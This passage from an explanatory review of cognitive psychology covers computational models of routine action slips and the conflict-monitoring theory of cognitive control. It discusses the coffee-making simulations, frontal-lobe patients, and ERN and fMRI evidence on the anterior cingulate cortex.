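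The first driver's lapse fits what people report about their own slips. Reason asked people to rate how distracted they had been on a scale from 1 to 7, and the median answer was 6 (Cooper and Shallice, 2000, *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*).

### A simulated cup of coffee

For almost twenty years the theory existed only in words, and Cooper and Shallice point out that nobody could properly test whether it would work. They therefore implemented contention scheduling as a computer program and had it make instant coffee in a simulation. The simulated breakfast tray held 13 objects, including a milk carton, two sources of sugar and several distractions such as a bowl of cereal and a packet of salt. The program had two simulated hands and 22 schemas, a few of them for irrelevant actions such as eating from a spoon.

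Activation in the program runs from 0 to 1. A schema at rest has an activation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.60. On each cycle, the program adds up the influences on a schema, combines them with most of what remains from the previous cycle, and squeezes the result back into the range from 0 to 1. Each schema excites itself and inhibits its competitors, and a little random noise breaks ties. The remaining input is a weighted average:

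input = *w* × (activation from above) + (1 − *w*) × (activation from the surroundings)

Activation from above comes from the supervisor, which activates the goal of making coffee, and from any source schema already selected. A source schema divides its activation by its number of subgoals and sends a share to the schemas for subgoals not yet achieved. Once all its subgoals are achieved, its self-excitation turns into inhibition, which deselects it and lets the next schema take over.

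In a typical run, the program carried out twelve actions in the right order over 397 cycles. It tore open a packet of coffee and poured it into the mug, added sugar with a spoon, then opened the milk and poured some in. Much of the order came from the surroundings. For example, before the program had picked up a spoon, it couldn't dip one into the sugar, so only the schema for picking things up received activation from the tray.

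When Cooper and Shallice then disturbed the program's settings, it made recognisable slips. They assumed that stress, tiredness or a second task causes a similar disturbance in people.

| Type of slip | Disturbance | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Capture error | Schemas excited themselves too much | Drank from the sugar bowl before making the coffee |
| Omission | Too little activation from above and from the surroundings | Opened the milk carton and put it down without pouring |
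| Repetition | Too much self-excitation or too little inhibition | Added sugar from the bowl, then from a packet, then poured from the packet again |
| Wrong object | More noise and weaker links from schemas to objects | Poured the cereal bowl into the coffee |

They also compared the program with a patient, HH, who had damage on the inner surface of both frontal lobes, mostly on the right. Myrna Schwartz and colleagues had filmed him at 28 hospital breakfasts. He could recognise the objects on his tray, but he put oatmeal into his coffee mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each. Early on, about 80 percent of his actions contributed nothing to the step he was working toward, but this fell to 20 percent as he recovered.

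Schwartz and colleagues thought that HH's control from above had weakened, which in the program means a lower *w*. Cooper and Shallice ran 50 trials at every setting of *w* from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. The program made coffee without errors only when *w* was between about 0.75 and 0.95. Between 0.60 and 0.75, it left out steps and repeated others, and the proportion of useless actions came closest to HH's at 0.60 to 0.62. Below 0.35, it mostly kept picking up one object and putting it down.

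The program only partly matches HH's behavior. Using the wrong object was among his most striking errors, but lowering *w* almost never produced it. Cooper and Shallice suggest that HH's other breakfast activities may have interfered with his coffee making, or that he had a second impairment in the links between schemas and objects. Some patients also repeat a whole subtask after doing something else in between, which the program never did.

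Schwartz and colleagues had objected that Shallice blamed errors in routine situations, such as breakfast, on a failure of the supervisor, which was supposed to handle unfamiliar ones. They thought that control from above might instead have weakened within the routine system itself. The simulation cannot distinguish these explanations, because *w* combines activation from the supervisor and from source schemas. It does show that an imbalance between goals and surroundings can disorganise behaviour in roughly the right way, wherever the imbalance arises.

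A different disturbance gave clearer support for the idea that contention scheduling can fail by itself. People with Parkinson's disease, who lack the chemical messenger dopamine in a part of the brain involved in starting movements, are often slow to begin an action but fairly normal once they have begun. When Cooper and Shallice reduced self-excitation relative to inhibition, the time to the first action rose from 113 cycles to 1,439, while the time for the rest of the task rose only from 390 to 445. The delay disappeared if the program had to add the coffee first, because fewer schemas were then competing at the start. Cooper and Shallice therefore predict that patients will be much less slow when a task leaves them little choice about what to do next.

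### A network without schemas

Cooper and Shallice had built the hierarchy of schemas into their program by hand. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) asked how anyone would learn such a hierarchy, since a learner would have to know where one routine ends and the next begins before storing each as a schema. They also objected that the program marked subgoals as completed with no explanation of the mechanism for doing so.

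Another of their objections concerns a waiter with three regular customers. One takes no sugar, one takes one spoonful and one takes two. If the waiter has a single schema for adding sugar, it cannot vary with the customer. If he has a separate schema for each amount, the theory ignores nearly everything the schemas share.

Botvinick and Plaut's alternative was a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with training. One group of units represented the object being looked at and the object being held. Another group represented possible actions, but no unit in the network represented a sequence of actions such as "add sugar" or "make coffee". The 50 hidden units between these groups also received their own previous activity as input, so the network carried a trace of its previous steps.

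They trained the network on four versions of a coffee routine and two of a tea routine. The version of the coffee routine shown in full has 37 steps, including shifts of gaze. After 20,000 passes through the training examples, the network completed all 300 test runs without an error. On some runs, it received an instruction to make coffee or tea only at the first step, so it had to preserve the instruction in its own activity. A version of the network trained on the waiter's three orders also got all of them right.

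To imitate distraction, Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the hidden units after each step. With a small amount of noise, the network made slips much like those in the diaries. The slips clustered at the transitions between subtasks and were usually a complete subtask in the wrong place. After adding coffee, sugar and cream, for example, the network sometimes added sugar again. Its hidden activity had gradually drifted toward the pattern for "no sugar yet", often several steps before the mistake. The drift had no visible effect until the next action depended on whether the sugar was in.

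The network also made a capture error, adding cream to tea, and Botvinick and Plaut tested whether practice affected it. When they trained the network on tea five times as often as coffee, the odds of the error were 0.02. The odds were 0.07 with equal training and 0.15 with five times as much training on coffee. The strength of the habit came from training, without anyone setting a threshold or a trigger.

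This model predicted the greater harm from mid-step interruptions in the coffee-making experiment. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) argue that the result supports some models of action over others. It fits poorly with Norman and Shallice's theory, because a bias needed at the junction should be most vulnerable there. They could reply that an earlier interruption makes the supervisory system lose the exception altogether, so that it has no bias to apply later. But their theory doesn't explain how the system retains information.

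Cooper and Shallice replied with further arguments and simulations in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006). They took Botvinick and Plaut to claim that schemas and goals are by-products of routine behaviour and do not cause it. They concluded that the network had theoretical and empirical difficulties, and that people need explicit schemas and goals that cause their behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that their critics had mistaken superficial details of the program for fundamental features of the theory.

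Later work kept parts of both positions. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* accepts the idea of a network without built-in schemas but criticises the original model for learning in an implausible way and having no real goals. It proposes learning from reward to fix both problems. A thesis on the same dispute, *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, reports two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures to changed circumstances quite readily. Their choices depended on more than which steps had usually gone together. This is a problem for any theory that treats routine action as only a record of past sequences.

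In both models, the surroundings prompt a habitual action, and overriding it requires a record of the current purpose that favours a different one. People slip when that record is weak or corrupted. The models differ over where an override could act. Norman and Shallice's supervisor can inhibit the schema for adding cream. Botvinick and Plaut's network has no separate unit for that schema, so an override would have to restore the whole pattern of activity that represents "this is tea".

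### When the supervisor is damaged

Norman and Shallice thought the supervisory system depended on the brain's prefrontal regions, largely because their description of it resembled the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria's account of what those regions do. If they were right, people with damage there should still manage routine actions but have trouble with the five kinds of task on the list.

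In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, the cards vary in several ways, such as colour and shape, and the patient has to work out which of these to sort by. After a while the rule changes. Patients with frontal damage tend to keep using the old rule even when the examiner tells them that they are wrong. The examiner has in effect detected the misfit for them, so their difficulty must lie at least partly in weakening the old response or finding a new one. In a 1974 study by Perret, patients with frontal damage were also the most impaired group on the Stroop task.

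Such patients can also be distractible, switching from one thing to another when they should stay with a task. Norman and Shallice explain both this and being stuck by the loss of the supervisor. Without it, contention scheduling alone determines which schema is selected. If one schema is much more active than the others, it is selected every time and the patient gets stuck. If several are about equally active, a small change in the surroundings is enough to make a different one the most active, and the patient switches. Animals with prefrontal damage show both problems too. The explanation predicts that the same patient should be stuck in a situation with one dominant habit and distractible in a situation with several weak ones.

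Some patients pick up and use objects that have nothing to do with their task, which neurologists call utilisation behaviour. They may start combing their hair just because a comb is within reach. In the theory, the object triggers its schema as it would in anyone, but the supervisory system does not suppress the schema. Cooper and Shallice noticed that at the lowest values of *w*, their program handled objects aimlessly, much like a patient whom Shallice and colleagues had described in 1989.

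Shallice and Paul Burgess designed the Hayling sentence test to measure how well people suppress a strong verbal response. The examiner reads out a sentence without its last word, such as "He posted the letter without a…". In the first part, the patient supplies a sensible ending as quickly as possible. In the second, the patient has to give a word that makes no sense there, such as "banana" instead of "stamp". In their 1996 study, patients with frontal damage had more trouble with the second part than patients with damage further back in the brain, and more often gave a word connected with the sentence.

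In the second part, healthy people often avoid having to hold back the expected word by preparing another before the sentence ends, for instance the name of something they can see in the room. Burgess and Shallice found less sign of such strategies in the frontal patients. A poor score can therefore mean that a patient could not hold back "stamp", or did not think of a strategy that would make holding it back unnecessary. Norman and Shallice's theory attributes both abilities to the supervisory system, although they seem quite different.

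### From one supervisor to several

Some patients with damage to the supervisory system failed one test of supervision while doing well on another. The original theory didn't predict this, because it treated the supervisor as a single mechanism with limited capacity, and damage to a single mechanism should impair everything it does, at least roughly in proportion.

In 1996 Shallice and Burgess divided the supervisory system's work in an unfamiliar situation into several processes. The person first has to come up with a new way of acting, which Shallice and Burgess treated as a temporary schema. The person then has to keep that schema in force while carrying it out, because no habit supports it. Meanwhile, the person has to check whether the schema is working, and change or abandon it if it is not.

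Donald Stuss and Michael Alexander reached a similar division in 2007 by comparing groups of patients with damage in different parts of the frontal lobes. They distinguished between energization, which starts and sustains a response, task setting, which links a signal to the right response, and monitoring, which checks performance over time. They connected energization with the upper inner part of the frontal lobes, task setting with the left outer side, and monitoring with the right outer side. Strokes and injuries are seldom confined to one of these areas, so the locations are less certain than the finding that the abilities can fail separately.

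Separating monitoring from the other supervisory functions matters most for explaining how people override a habit. One patient might notice that a habit is wrong but be unable to boost the alternative, while another might boost it easily once someone else pointed out the need. These patients are hard to tell apart in Norman and Shallice's model because it has only a single supervisor.

### What calls the supervisor in?

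Dividing the supervisor does not explain what activates it. Norman and Shallice list the kinds of situation that require the supervisor, but several entries assume that the person has already recognised the situation. Troubleshooting begins with "an unexpected error", but the theory has no mechanism for detecting one. An action counts as dangerous only if the person judges it to be. To overcome a habit, the supervisor must inhibit the habitual schema, but this requires some prior signal that the habit is wrong.

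Their discussion of will has the same difficulty. Following a suggestion from the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade, they add that a willed act needs a "mandated decision", which is conscious knowledge that the person is to reach a particular end. The supervisor produces its bias only after this decision, but they do not say what produces the decision.

Norman and Shallice give the supervisor the ability to monitor what the person is doing, but this doesn't explain what gets it involved. They explain capture errors by saying that the supervisor was not involved, so nothing was monitoring the action. Using monitoring to explain the supervisor's involvement is therefore circular, because the supervisor would already have to be involved to notice the problem that should get it involved.

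Cooper and Shallice's program has the same gap. It marks its subgoals as completed but cannot detect or correct errors, such as drinking from the sugar bowl, because Cooper and Shallice assigned those functions to the supervisor and simulated only contention scheduling.

The theory describes how a strong enough bias toward looking right would have overridden Churchill's habit, but it does not identify any event on Fifth Avenue that should have triggered that bias.

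## How does conflict monitoring decide when more control is needed?

Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the trigger for more control is conflict, the simultaneous activation of responses that a person cannot carry out together. In their theory, a system in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) measures conflict and passes the amount to other systems, which use it to set how strongly they bias perception and action. The measuring system needs no information about the task or which response is correct.

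They argue that a complete theory must explain how people recruit, adjust and withdraw control. People often find out that a task needs control only by attempting it. In the Stroop task, for example, the word interferes more on the first one or two trials of a block than on later ones. People also adjust control as they go. They tend to slow down after a mistake, and the word interferes less when incongruent trials are common than when they are rare. With practice, a difficult task becomes more automatic, so something has to reduce control without making performance worse.

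### Why conflict might show that control is too weak

The theory starts from the common view that control keeps mental processes from interfering with one another. The brain does many things at once, and processes that share a pathway can interfere. In a 1975 experiment by Shaffer, people who tried to type from dictation while reading aloud did both much worse than usual. When two tasks interfere like this, people sometimes type a word they should have spoken. If control normally prevents such interference, then conflict between processes is a sign that there is too little control.

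The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had suggested by 1960 that conflict leads people to change what they attend to, which then reduces the conflict. Soar, a problem-solving program from the 1980s, also searched for a new approach when it had selected two incompatible steps. Botvinick and colleagues find the same idea implied in Norman and Shallice's theory. Contention scheduling is meant to prevent conflict between schemas, so the supervisor presumably steps in when that fails. Norman and Shallice did not say this, but it would fill the gap in their account.

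### Putting a number on conflict

Berlyne set out three criteria for a measure of conflict. It should increase with the activation of the competing responses and with the number of them, and it should be greatest when they are equally active. His own measure required converting activations into probabilities. To avoid this, Botvinick and colleagues used a quantity called energy, which the physicist John Hopfield had defined for neural networks in 1982:

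*E* = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ are the activations of two units, each representing a possible response, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so *w*ᵢⱼ is negative, and the minus sign at the front makes the energy positive.

The formula appears without a constant in Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, and in Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*. Blais and colleagues point out that it counts each pair of units twice, once in each direction. Some versions correct for this with a factor of one half, which scales every value equally and so does not affect comparisons.

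For two responses joined by a connection of −1, the energy is 2 × *a*₁ × *a*₂. Some invented activations show how it varies.

| Situation | First response | Second response | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one active | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unequally active | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Equally active, same total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both strongly active | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

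A response with no active competitor produces no conflict, however strong it is. Adding competitors raises the energy, as Berlyne wanted. Three responses, each with an activation of 0.5, give an energy of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for two.

The equal-activation criterion holds only if the total activation stays the same. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, an article about how people monitor their own speech, gives an example in which the total changes. Two responses at 0.3 are evenly matched, while a response at 0.9 easily dominates one at 0.1, but the product of the activations is 0.09 in both cases. The article says that energy works well in some networks but advises against relying on it in all of them.

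The brain could measure something similar without multiplication. Incompatible responses might all excite a shared group of inhibitory cells. Two active responses would excite this group more than one would, so a monitor would only need to track the group's activity. Botvinick and colleagues offered this as one possibility among several and had no data to choose between them.

One alternative they discuss comes from a vehicle Pomerleau described in 1992, in which a neural network steered using a video camera. On an ordinary road, the network's output formed a single smooth peak around one steering direction. At a fork, the network activated steering directions for both roads, so its output no longer had this shape. The system measured how far the output was from the nearest normal output, and if the difference was large, it sought steering guidance from elsewhere.

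### Three simulations of the ACC

Researchers had found the ACC active when people override a strong response, when they choose among several acceptable responses, and when they make mistakes. Botvinick and colleagues wanted to show that conflict could explain all three. For each case, they took a published computer model of one task and added a unit whose activity equalled the energy among the competing responses. They kept the models' original settings rather than adjusting them to fit the brain data, but they chose models that shared their general view of how the brain processes information.

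Botvinick and colleagues simulated the Stroop task using a network by Cohen and Huston, with one pathway from the ink colour to the response and another from the word to the response. The habit of reading is represented only by stronger connections in the word pathway. In PsyNeuLink's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a later reconstruction of the simulation, the connection to the response has a strength of 2.5 for words and 1.5 for colours. Two other units represent the colour-naming and word-reading tasks. Control consists of activating the colour-naming unit, which strengthens the colour pathway.

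If the word GREEN appears in red, the two pathways activate different responses, and the energy rises while both are active. In the simulation, it rose higher on incongruent trials like this one than on congruent trials or on neutral trials, where the word did not name a colour. It also rose higher on incongruent trials when the colour-naming unit received less input. In this model, then, conflict indicates when control is too weak, and brain-imaging studies by the same group found a similar pattern in the ACC.

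The second simulation involved completing a word from its first letters. Given FI and two blanks, for example, a person might answer FISH, FIND, FINE or FIRE. Botvinick and colleagues used a well-known model of reading in which units for different words inhibit one another. When the model received the whole word FISH, the unit for FISH quickly suppressed weak competitors such as FIST. When it received only FI, many words competed until one won. Across 20 words, whole words produced a small, brief rise in energy, while word beginnings produced a much larger and longer one.

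Sometimes two words tied and neither won. These ties don't fully explain the difference, because it remained when Botvinick and colleagues changed the model to prevent them.

Every completion is acceptable in this task, so no habit needs overriding. High conflict may mean only that a person has several good options and no strong reason to prefer one, so it does not show that a habit is wrong.

### Why conflict peaks after a mistake

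The third simulation used a model of the flanker task with units for the letters at each position, attention to each position, and the two responses. The model also adds random noise at every step.

Sometimes the noise gives the wrong response a head start, and that response passes its threshold before the model has fully processed the middle letter. Activation continues to flow from the middle letter to the correct response, so both responses are briefly active and the energy peaks just after the mistake. On correct trials, most of the conflict comes before the response. The flankers may activate the wrong response early on, but the correct one overcomes it and then suppresses its remaining activation.

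This gives a simple explanation of why the ERN peaks just after a mistake. Many researchers thought this brain potential came from a process that compares a person's response with the correct one, much like the checks in Norman's account of slips. Botvinick and colleagues asked how the brain could have the correct response available while it was making the wrong one. If the correct response has also become active, then both responses are active at once, and a monitor can detect that without comparing them.

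In a 1999 study, Gehring and Fencsik recorded muscle activity in both hands during the flanker task. When people corrected a mistake, the activity in the two hands usually overlapped, and the error-related negativity (ERN) coincided with the overlap. In another experiment, people had to wait two seconds before responding, and their mistakes produced no ERN, presumably because the competition between responses was over by then.

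However, a similar brain potential can appear when people receive a signal that they have just made a mistake, and it is hard to see which responses would be competing at that point. Botvinick and colleagues concluded that conflict is probably only one of several signs of trouble that the ACC responds to. Pain may be another. They thought conflict was special because it can come before a failure, as "an early warning system", while pain and negative feedback come afterwards.

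### Testing the conflict account of the ERN

To make more detailed predictions, Yeung and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials with the flanker model and subtracted the conflict on correct trials from the conflict on error trials. The difference appeared around the time of the response and peaked 80 milliseconds later, much like the ERN.

They then turned to two findings that seemed to contradict the theory. If the ERN reflects conflict, we might expect a smaller one after correct responses to incongruent rows, but researchers had not found it. In the model, the conflict on these trials is almost over by the time of the response, so there is no reason to expect a potential afterwards.

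Mistakes on congruent rows also produce a larger ERN than mistakes on incongruent rows, although incongruent rows are supposed to cause more conflict. The model produced the same result. After a wrong response to HHH, all three letters support the correct response, so it becomes active quickly and competes strongly with the mistake. With SHS, the flankers continue to support the mistake, and the correct response builds up more slowly.

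The ERN is also larger when experimenters ask people to be accurate than when they ask them to be fast. Gehring and colleagues suggested in 1993 that mistakes matter more to people who are trying to be accurate. Yeung and colleagues reproduced the effect without including the importance of mistakes in the model. To simulate the accuracy instructions, they raised the response threshold and focused attention more strongly on the middle letter. After a mistake, the stronger focus activated the correct response faster, which increased the conflict.

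They gave a similar explanation for an experiment by Holroyd and Coles, in which one target letter appeared on 80 percent of trials. Mistakes on the common letter produced a larger ERN than mistakes on the rare one. Holroyd and Coles thought this was because people did not expect to get the common letter wrong. In the model, the bias toward the common letter's response was enough to produce this difference, because that response became active quickly after a mistake. The model fitted the data fairly well overall, but underestimated the ERN for rare letters with conflicting flankers.

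In a new experiment, Yeung and colleagues recorded EEG from 16 students who responded to the middle arrow in a row of five. Correct responses took an average of 421 milliseconds on incongruent rows and 352 on congruent ones. The students made mistakes on 18.7 percent of incongruent rows and 2.1 percent of congruent ones. If the theory was right, conflict on correct trials should also produce a brain potential, but before the response. The most likely candidate was the N2, a negative potential that appears roughly a quarter to a third of a second after the stimulus.

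The difference in the N2 between incongruent and congruent trials peaked 88 milliseconds before the response, and the ERN peaked 56 milliseconds after it. The model had predicted this 144-millisecond gap exactly. The estimated sources of the two potentials were 1.1 centimetres apart, close enough that they could be the same area, given the precision of the method. But the model did not reproduce how much larger the ERN was than the N2, and it made both last too long.

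Yeung and colleagues also tested whether people could use conflict to detect their own mistakes. They simulated a detector that signalled an error whenever the conflict after a response passed a threshold. In the accuracy condition, it could catch 75 percent of errors while giving false alarms on only 4.5 percent of correct trials. But correct trials were about ten times as common as errors, so only 62 percent of its signals followed actual errors.

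The detector improved greatly when it excluded conflict during roughly the first tenth of a second after the response. It then caught up to 95 percent of errors in the accuracy condition, and fewer than 3 percent of its signals were false. People in comparable experiments report 80 to 95 percent of their errors, and 7 to 9 percent of their reports are false alarms. Yeung and colleagues chose the delay and threshold that worked best, so the results show that conflict can be used to detect errors this accurately, but don't establish that people detect errors this way.

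The ERN may partly reflect the override itself. In *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips*, Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025) analysed EEG recordings from 30 people and measured how long they held down each key. People released the key sooner when they had pressed the wrong one, and the size and timing of the ERN varied with how long they held it. Pfister and colleagues conclude that the ERN reflects an immediate attempt to cancel the wrong movement, as well as the detection of the mistake. The correlation does not show whether the cancelling produces the ERN or both have a common cause.

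### Turning conflict into control

Measuring conflict is useful only if it changes what a person does. Botvinick and colleagues therefore connected the conflict unit to the part of each model that exerted control. After every trial, the following rule sets the strength of control, *C*, for the next one:

*C*(*t* + 1) = λ*C*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(α*E*(*t*) + β)

*C*(*t*) is the strength of control on the current trial, and *E*(*t*) is the conflict on that trial. The constants α and β convert conflict into units of control. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much earlier trials influence control. If λ is close to 1, control changes slowly and reflects many past trials. If it is close to 0, control depends almost entirely on the most recent trial.

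In the flanker simulation, λ was 0.5, α was 4.41 and β was 1.08. Suppose *C* is 1.5 and a trial produces a conflict of 0.3, a value invented for illustration. The new value is

*C* = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (4.41 × 0.3 + 1.08) ≈ 1.95

If the trial produces no conflict, the new value is

*C* = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.08 = 1.29

In this model, *C* is the input to attention for the middle letter, and the two sides split the rest of a total of 3. At the start, the middle receives 1.5 and each side half as much, 0.75. After the trial with conflict, the middle receives 1.95 and each side about 0.52, so the middle gets nearly four times as much as either side. After the trial without conflict, the middle receives 1.29 and each side about 0.86, so attention is spread more evenly and the flankers have more influence.

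The same rule also reduces control when conflict is low. If *C* has risen to 1.95 and the next three trials produce no conflict, it falls to about 1.52, 1.30 and 1.19, and would eventually settle at 1.08 if conflict stayed absent. From a starting value of 1.5, conflict above about 0.095 tightens attention and conflict below that relaxes it.

This gives one answer to each of the three questions. Conflict recruits control, changes in conflict adjust it, and control fades when conflict stays low. The simulations did not include the gradual learning that makes a task automatic, so they tested the fading of control only over short periods. But an imaging study in which people thought of verbs to go with nouns fits the idea. Once people had rehearsed their answers, the task no longer produced detectable extra activity in the ACC, but the activity returned when they received a new list.

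### Three patterns in behaviour

Botvinick and colleagues tested the rule against three sets of published data. In the model, both the effect of control and the value of λ depended on the task.

| Task | What control changes | λ | Weight of the latest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker | Attention to the middle letter | 0.5 | 50% |
| Stroop | Input to the colour-naming unit | 0.95 | 5% |
| Choice between two lines | Readiness to respond | 0.75 | 25% |

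The flanker data came from a 1992 study by Gratton, Coles and Donchin, in which congruent and incongruent rows were equally common and appeared in random order. After an incongruent row, people responded faster to another incongruent row but more slowly to a congruent one. Errors followed the same pattern. Interference was therefore smaller after an incongruent row than after a congruent one, which psychologists call the congruency sequence effect.

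The loop reproduced the pattern. An incongruent row caused conflict, which narrowed attention for the next trial. Narrow attention limits the flankers' influence, which helps when they support the wrong response but hurts when they support the right one. This explains why people became slower on congruent rows, which a general increase in effort would not easily explain. Botvinick and colleagues reduced the noise in the model to match the data more closely, but the pattern appeared without this change.

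The Stroop data come from a 1992 study by Tzelgov, Henik and Berger, in which 12.5, 25 or 37.5 percent of trials were incongruent. Each condition had as many congruent trials as incongruent ones, and the remaining trials used neutral words. The more incongruent trials there were, the less they slowed people down compared with neutral ones. The advantage of congruent over neutral trials did not change reliably.

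The model again behaved similarly. Frequent incongruent trials kept the colour-naming unit strongly active, so the word had less influence. With λ at 0.95, a single trial had little effect, and the influence of past conflict took about 14 trials to halve. Control in this simulation therefore depended more on the overall difficulty of the block than on the last word.

The third data set concerned what people do after a mistake. In experiments Laming published in 1968, people saw a series of lines and pressed a button to show which of two standard lines each one resembled. Their mistakes were faster than their average correct response. For a few trials after a mistake, they were slower and more accurate than usual, and then they gradually returned to normal. Trials close together also tended to have similar reaction times, even when people made no mistakes.

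This task had no distracting word or flankers to suppress, so control in the model acted through a priming unit, which raised the activation of both responses before the line appeared. Strong priming made responses fast but error-prone, because even the wrong response started close to its threshold. Botvinick and colleagues set α to −0.05 so that conflict reduced the priming. After a mistake, the model became slower and more accurate for several trials, as people do.

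With the same settings, the model also reproduced the similarity between neighbouring reaction times. Laming had explained this similarity separately from the slowing after errors, but in the model both result from gradual changes in control. Gehring and colleagues reported in 1993 that people slow down more after mistakes with a larger ERN, and the model likewise slowed down more after mistakes with more conflict.

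In this account, people slow down after a mistake because mistakes usually involve a lot of conflict, not because of the mistake itself. A correct response that involves just as much conflict should therefore also make people more careful. Botvinick and colleagues suggested testing this by making some stimuli harder to see. People should be slower and more accurate after a correct response to a badly degraded stimulus than after one to a slightly degraded stimulus.

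The three simulations show that one simple rule can produce all these patterns, but they do not show that the brain uses it. Botvinick and colleagues chose λ, α and β separately for each task and decided in advance what control would change. They report that the general patterns did not depend on the exact values, so careful fitting is less likely to explain them.

### What the signal has to specify

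In the simulations, the conflict signal is a single number, with no information about which responses were competing or why. In the Stroop model, a high value strengthens colour naming equally for every colour.

This turned out to be too general to explain some results. In a 2003 Stroop experiment by Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels, half of all trials were congruent, but some items were mostly congruent and others mostly incongruent. People showed more interference on the mostly congruent items. They could not have produced this difference by concentrating harder on colour naming in general, because the two kinds of item were mixed and they did not know which was coming next.

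Blais and colleagues simulated 1,000 such lists with a slightly different version of the Stroop model. When conflict strengthened the whole colour pathway, interference was almost the same for mostly congruent and mostly incongruent items (164.2 and 163.5 processing cycles). They then changed the model so that conflict on a trial strengthened control only for the colour that had appeared. This produced interference of 191.5 cycles for mostly congruent items and 161.3 for mostly incongruent ones. People show a difference in the same direction.

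In this version, conflict could still trigger more control, but the system has to track which items produced it. Blais and colleagues argue that the same item-level mechanism might also explain why interference falls when incongruent trials are common throughout a list. If so, an apparent general increase in concentration may be many small adjustments to particular items.

Botvinick and colleagues left open how much information the conflict signal carries. They noted that a monitor that identified which responses were competing could in principle help decide what control should do, as well as how strong it should be, but they did not simulate this. In their models, the instructions had already set the task, either naming the colour or attending to the middle letter, and conflict changed only the strength of control.

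Conflict on one trial changes control on the next, and Botvinick and colleagues knew of no evidence that control could adjust within a single trial. That works well in an experiment with hundreds of similar trials, but a pedestrian who looks the wrong way may need the correction before taking another step. Even if the correction came in time, the loop could strengthen the goal of looking right only if that goal was already active.

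## How well does the evidence support conflict monitoring?

The simulations mostly reproduced results that were already published, so they were not a very severe test of the theory. Three of the theory's claims need separate evidence: that the brain registers conflict, that the ACC does the registering, and that registering conflict strengthens control. The brain might register conflict in a different area, or register it without using it to adjust control.

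### The ACC in the scanner

A detector of mistakes should respond only to errors, while a detector of conflict should also respond when people override a strong tendency and answer correctly. Botvinick and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which Cameron Carter, Botvinick and others compared these predictions by scanning 13 people with fMRI during a letter task. People saw pairs of letters and pressed one key for an A followed by an X, and another key for any other pair. Because 70 percent of the pairs were A then X, people who saw an A got ready to press the first key and had to hold back if a different letter came next. An X after some other letter also tempted them to press the first key. People made errors on more than 6 percent of these two kinds of trials, compared with less than 2 percent of the rest.

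To collect more mistakes, the researchers also ran a version with 90 percent of the pixels missing from the letters, which raised the error rate from 2.5 to 29.8 percent. The same part of the ACC was more active both when people made a mistake and when they answered a tempting trial correctly. Some areas in the lateral prefrontal cortex responded to mistakes but not to the temptation.

An area that exerts control might also be active when people override a strong response. Botvinick and others therefore looked for trials on which control was weak but conflict was strong, such as an incongruent flanker row that follows a congruent one. In their 1999 fMRI experiment, the ACC was more active on these rows than on incongruent rows that followed incongruent ones. It was therefore most active when control was weakest, which is the wrong way round for an area that exerts control. (One sentence in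 the 2001 article gives the opposite order of rows. This must be a slip, because the same sentence says that control was weak on the trials with more activity.)

Carter, Macdonald and colleagues found the same relationship in the Stroop task (*Parsing executive processes*, 2000). They varied control indirectly by changing how often incongruent words appeared. The ACC responded when conflict was high and control was less engaged, but not when control was engaged and conflict was reduced.

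Botvinick and colleagues also describe an experiment by Barch and others in which people thought of a verb to go with a noun. For "bell", most people think of "ring", and someone who says "hear" probably had to choose among several candidates. The ACC was more active when people gave a less obvious verb, and no other area showed this effect.

### Conflict or time?

People usually respond more slowly on trials with more conflict. A brain area that stays active longer can produce a larger fMRI signal even if its activity is no stronger at any moment, so the ACC results might reflect only slower responses.

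Grinband and colleagues (2011) scanned people during a Stroop task. Activity in the upper part of the inner frontal lobes, including the ACC, rose with response time on both congruent and incongruent trials. When they compared trials with similar response times, activity no longer differed between the two types. They concluded that the region tracks time on task and does not respond to conflict.

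Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick replied the same year that this conclusion wrongly assumed that every incongruent trial involves more conflict than every congruent one. In their models, random noise can cause conflict even on a congruent trial, so a slow congruent trial can involve more conflict than a fast incongruent one. They also argued that Grinband and colleagues had simulated the theory incorrectly, and that a correct simulation produced the pattern in the data.

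The reply defends the theory but weakens some of the evidence for it. If conflict and response time normally rise together, many of the imaging results fit both explanations equally well. Cases where they don't rise together are more informative, such as fast mistakes in the flanker task, which still produce an ERN. Time on task alone would not explain that, although the ERN and the fMRI signal may not come from exactly the same cells.

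*Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (Curley, Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) also separates the ERN from mental effort. In this EEG experiment, 30 young adults looked at pairs of lines and pressed a key only for a target that appeared on 10 percent of trials. In one version, they compared the two lines with each other. In the other, they compared both lines with a length they had to remember. People pressed by mistake more often when they had nothing to remember, and those mistakes produced a larger ERN. Curley and colleagues had expected the memory version to be harder and to produce the larger ERN.

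Curley and colleagues propose that keeping a length in mind prepared people before the lines appeared, which reduced the competition afterwards. A computer model based on this idea gave similar results, but they built it after seeing the data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the ERN is not a simple measure of effort than that conflict causes it.

### Recordings from single neurons

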